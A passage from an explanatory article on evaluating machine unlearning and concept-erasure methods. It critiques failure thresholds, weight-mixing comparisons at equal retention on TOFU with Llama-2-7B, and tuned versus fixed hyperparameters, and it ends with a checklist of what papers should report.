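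The threshold also sets a different standard for celebrities than for styles and objects. The averages imply that the original model's response was about 0.3 for styles and objects and about 0.95 for celebrities, so a reduction of 0.035 is roughly 12% of the response for a style or object and 4% for a celebrity. Failure rates based on a percentage reduction would be easier to compare across categories, especially if the paper gave them for several thresholds.

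Another score in the same paper depends on which anchors are compared. An anchor gets full credit for erasure if it achieves at least 80% of the best suppression among them, with a minimum of 5%. An anchor that suppresses a concept by 40% therefore gets full credit if the best anchor achieves 50%, but only half if someone adds an anchor that achieves 100%. With a fixed standard, an anchor's credit would not depend on the others.

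### Comparing methods at equal retention

It is often impossible to rank two methods when one forgets more and the other retains more. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, suggest making retention equal and then comparing only how much each model has forgotten. They do this by mixing the weights from before and after erasure:

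θ_mix = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the fully edited model at α = 1. A binary search finds the largest α at which the mixed model keeps at least a chosen share of the original retention, called the floor. Each step halves the search interval, so ten steps narrow it to about 0.001. Extraction strength measures both retention and forgetting, and a high value means that the model can still produce the answers.

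The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after erasure aimed at 5% of the authors in TOFU. Before erasure, extraction strength was 0.83 for the other authors ("kept") and 0.77 for the authors to be erased ("targeted"). A good result is a high value for kept authors and a low value for targeted ones.

| Method | Unmixed: kept | Unmixed: targeted | 40% floor: kept | 40% floor: targeted | 90% floor: kept | 90% floor: targeted |
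|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL Min | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Without mixing, gradient ascent removes all the target knowledge but also destroys the model, while NPO removes slightly less and preserves much more. With mixing and the floor at 90%, gradient ascent has to restore almost everything it removed, and NPO is clearly better. Mixing needs no further training and makes it harder for a method to score well by damaging the model.

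Wang and colleagues argue that mixing is a suitable control because retention and forgetting both change smoothly and almost steadily with α, whereas changing a method's own constants takes more computation and has less predictable effects. This smoothness makes the search work, but it does not make the comparison fair, and several results in their tables are reasons for caution.

The ranking of methods can change with the floor. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama, gradient ascent was third of six methods with a 40% floor and last with a 90% floor. Wang and colleagues write that rankings do not change, which is nearly true for their smaller model, Phi-1.5, but not for Llama. A researcher should repeat the comparison with several floors, or explain why a particular floor matches the intended use.

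Retention is also not always equal after mixing. A 90% floor on Llama corresponds to an extraction strength of 0.745, but the values in the main comparison range from 0.70 to 0.79, and 7 of the 18 are below the floor. One possible reason is that the published search returns the last α tested, whether or not it passed. Returning the highest α that passed would fix this. At the 40% floor, NPO retains more than required even without mixing. Because mixing can only bring a model closer to the original, it cannot make NPO forget more in exchange for lower retention, as a stronger setting might.

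The most serious difficulty is that comparing methods at equal retention does not remove the effect of the constants. Mixing did not compensate even for the number of epochs, which mainly determines how far training goes. For KL Min on the same task, extraction strength for the targeted authors after mixing was 0.58 with one epoch of training, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with three and 0.10 with the usual five. It also varied with the weight of the penalty that protects other answers, and was 0.69 at a weight of 1, 0.10 at 10 and 0.35 at 50. At a weight of 1, KL Min would have done almost as badly as gradient ascent instead of ranking first.

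These variations mean that the path between the two sets of weights depends on how training reached the second set. Comparing mixed models is still useful, but only if each method is tuned first, and the result describes each method combined with mixing. A few of the tuning results show zero retention after mixing. A search that worked properly could not have returned these, because a small enough α always gives almost the original model, so they are probably failed runs.

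Methods such as EBSG and GUARD-IT leave the weights unchanged, so mixing does not apply to them. Instead, a researcher can lower the erasure strength until retention reaches the required minimum. In the invented example, requiring 90% retention leaves A with 1% leakage and B with 15%. Lowering the requirement to 84% keeps A's leakage at 1% but reduces B's to 3%.

### Tuned settings or fixed ones

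Tuning each method separately shows what it can do. When methods share constants instead, differences in their results may reflect those constants more than the methods themselves, as the results for KL Min show. Researchers deciding whether an idea is worth developing should use tuned results, with a similar search for every method and a final test on data not used for tuning.

A user may not be able to tune so thoroughly. Kil and colleagues set EBSG's four constants (the scale, the gate threshold and two mask thresholds) separately for each concept, so their seven harmful concepts required 28 values on each image model. Chew and colleagues also chose the best epoch separately for each group of concepts. A company that must erase one concept could tune this way if it had suitable test prompts, but a service that receives hundreds of removal requests probably could not, and would get results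 closer to those of a fixed setting.

Kil and colleagues tried a single configuration for all seven concepts, and it did less well than tuning each concept separately. With separate tuning, EBSG's average success rate was 73.6%, and the next-best method in their main comparison reached 57.6%. The shared configuration would have to lower EBSG's average by more than 16 points to put it behind that method. That margin is reassuring about the ranking, but users also need to know how much the success rate falls without separate tuning. Kil and colleagues list the need for some calibration on new concepts as a limitation.

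Their results for Safe Latent Diffusion's four presets allow a similar calculation. The table gives the average success rate over the same seven concepts for different ways of choosing a preset.

| How the preset is chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Always Max, as in the main comparison | 39.5% |
| For each concept, the best preset on the other six | 45.0% |
| For each concept, the best preset on that concept | 49.1% |

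The second rule selects a preset for each concept using only results for the other concepts, as a user facing a new concept would have to. It selects Strong every time. The third rule selects the preset separately for each concept and gains about four points, but some of that gain is luck because the same 60 prompts per concept are used both to select the preset and to score it. The choice of preset therefore changes Safe Latent Diffusion's average by almost ten points. Even at its best, Safe Latent Diffusion remains far behind EBSG, so the ranking of these two methods does not depend on the preset.

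Fixed settings can also be misleading, because a method's inventors often tune its default values, sometimes on the same benchmark that later papers use. A method with such defaults can look robust next to one whose defaults come from a different model. Testing fixed settings on new concepts and models reduces this advantage.

For most purposes a paper should give both the tuned and the fixed-setting results, because the difference between them measures robustness. In the invented example, method A is better for someone who can test several strengths on each concept, and method B is better for someone who has to use one strength everywhere. A reader therefore can't choose between them from the best score or the width of the range without knowing who will use the method. If a missed concept could cause serious harm, the fixed-setting result should count for more, since an operator may not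 discover that the constants were wrong until the model has produced the harmful content.

### What a paper should report

A claim that a method is robust to its constants is checkable if the paper gives:

- The standards for leakage and retention that the authors chose before the sweep, including the detector and its cut-off, and the results for slightly stricter and looser standards.
- The range and spacing of every constant in the sweep, the reason for that range, and the values of everything held constant. If the best setting is at the edge, the authors should extend the range or say that they have not found its limit.
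- Leakage and retention separately for every setting, including the failed ones, with the number of prompts and random seeds. Readers can then calculate the width of the range, the failure rate and the worst case for their own standards.
- The search range and number of runs for each competing method. A ranking is weak if one method had a wider search, as RMU did on Qwen.
- The score with separate tuning next to the score with one fixed setting, and an explanation of how the authors chose that setting.
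- Results on at least one concept and one model that had no influence on the constants, both with the constants carried over and after retuning.
- For comparisons at equal retention, the results before mixing, the retention that each model actually reached, the value of α, and the ranking for more than one floor.
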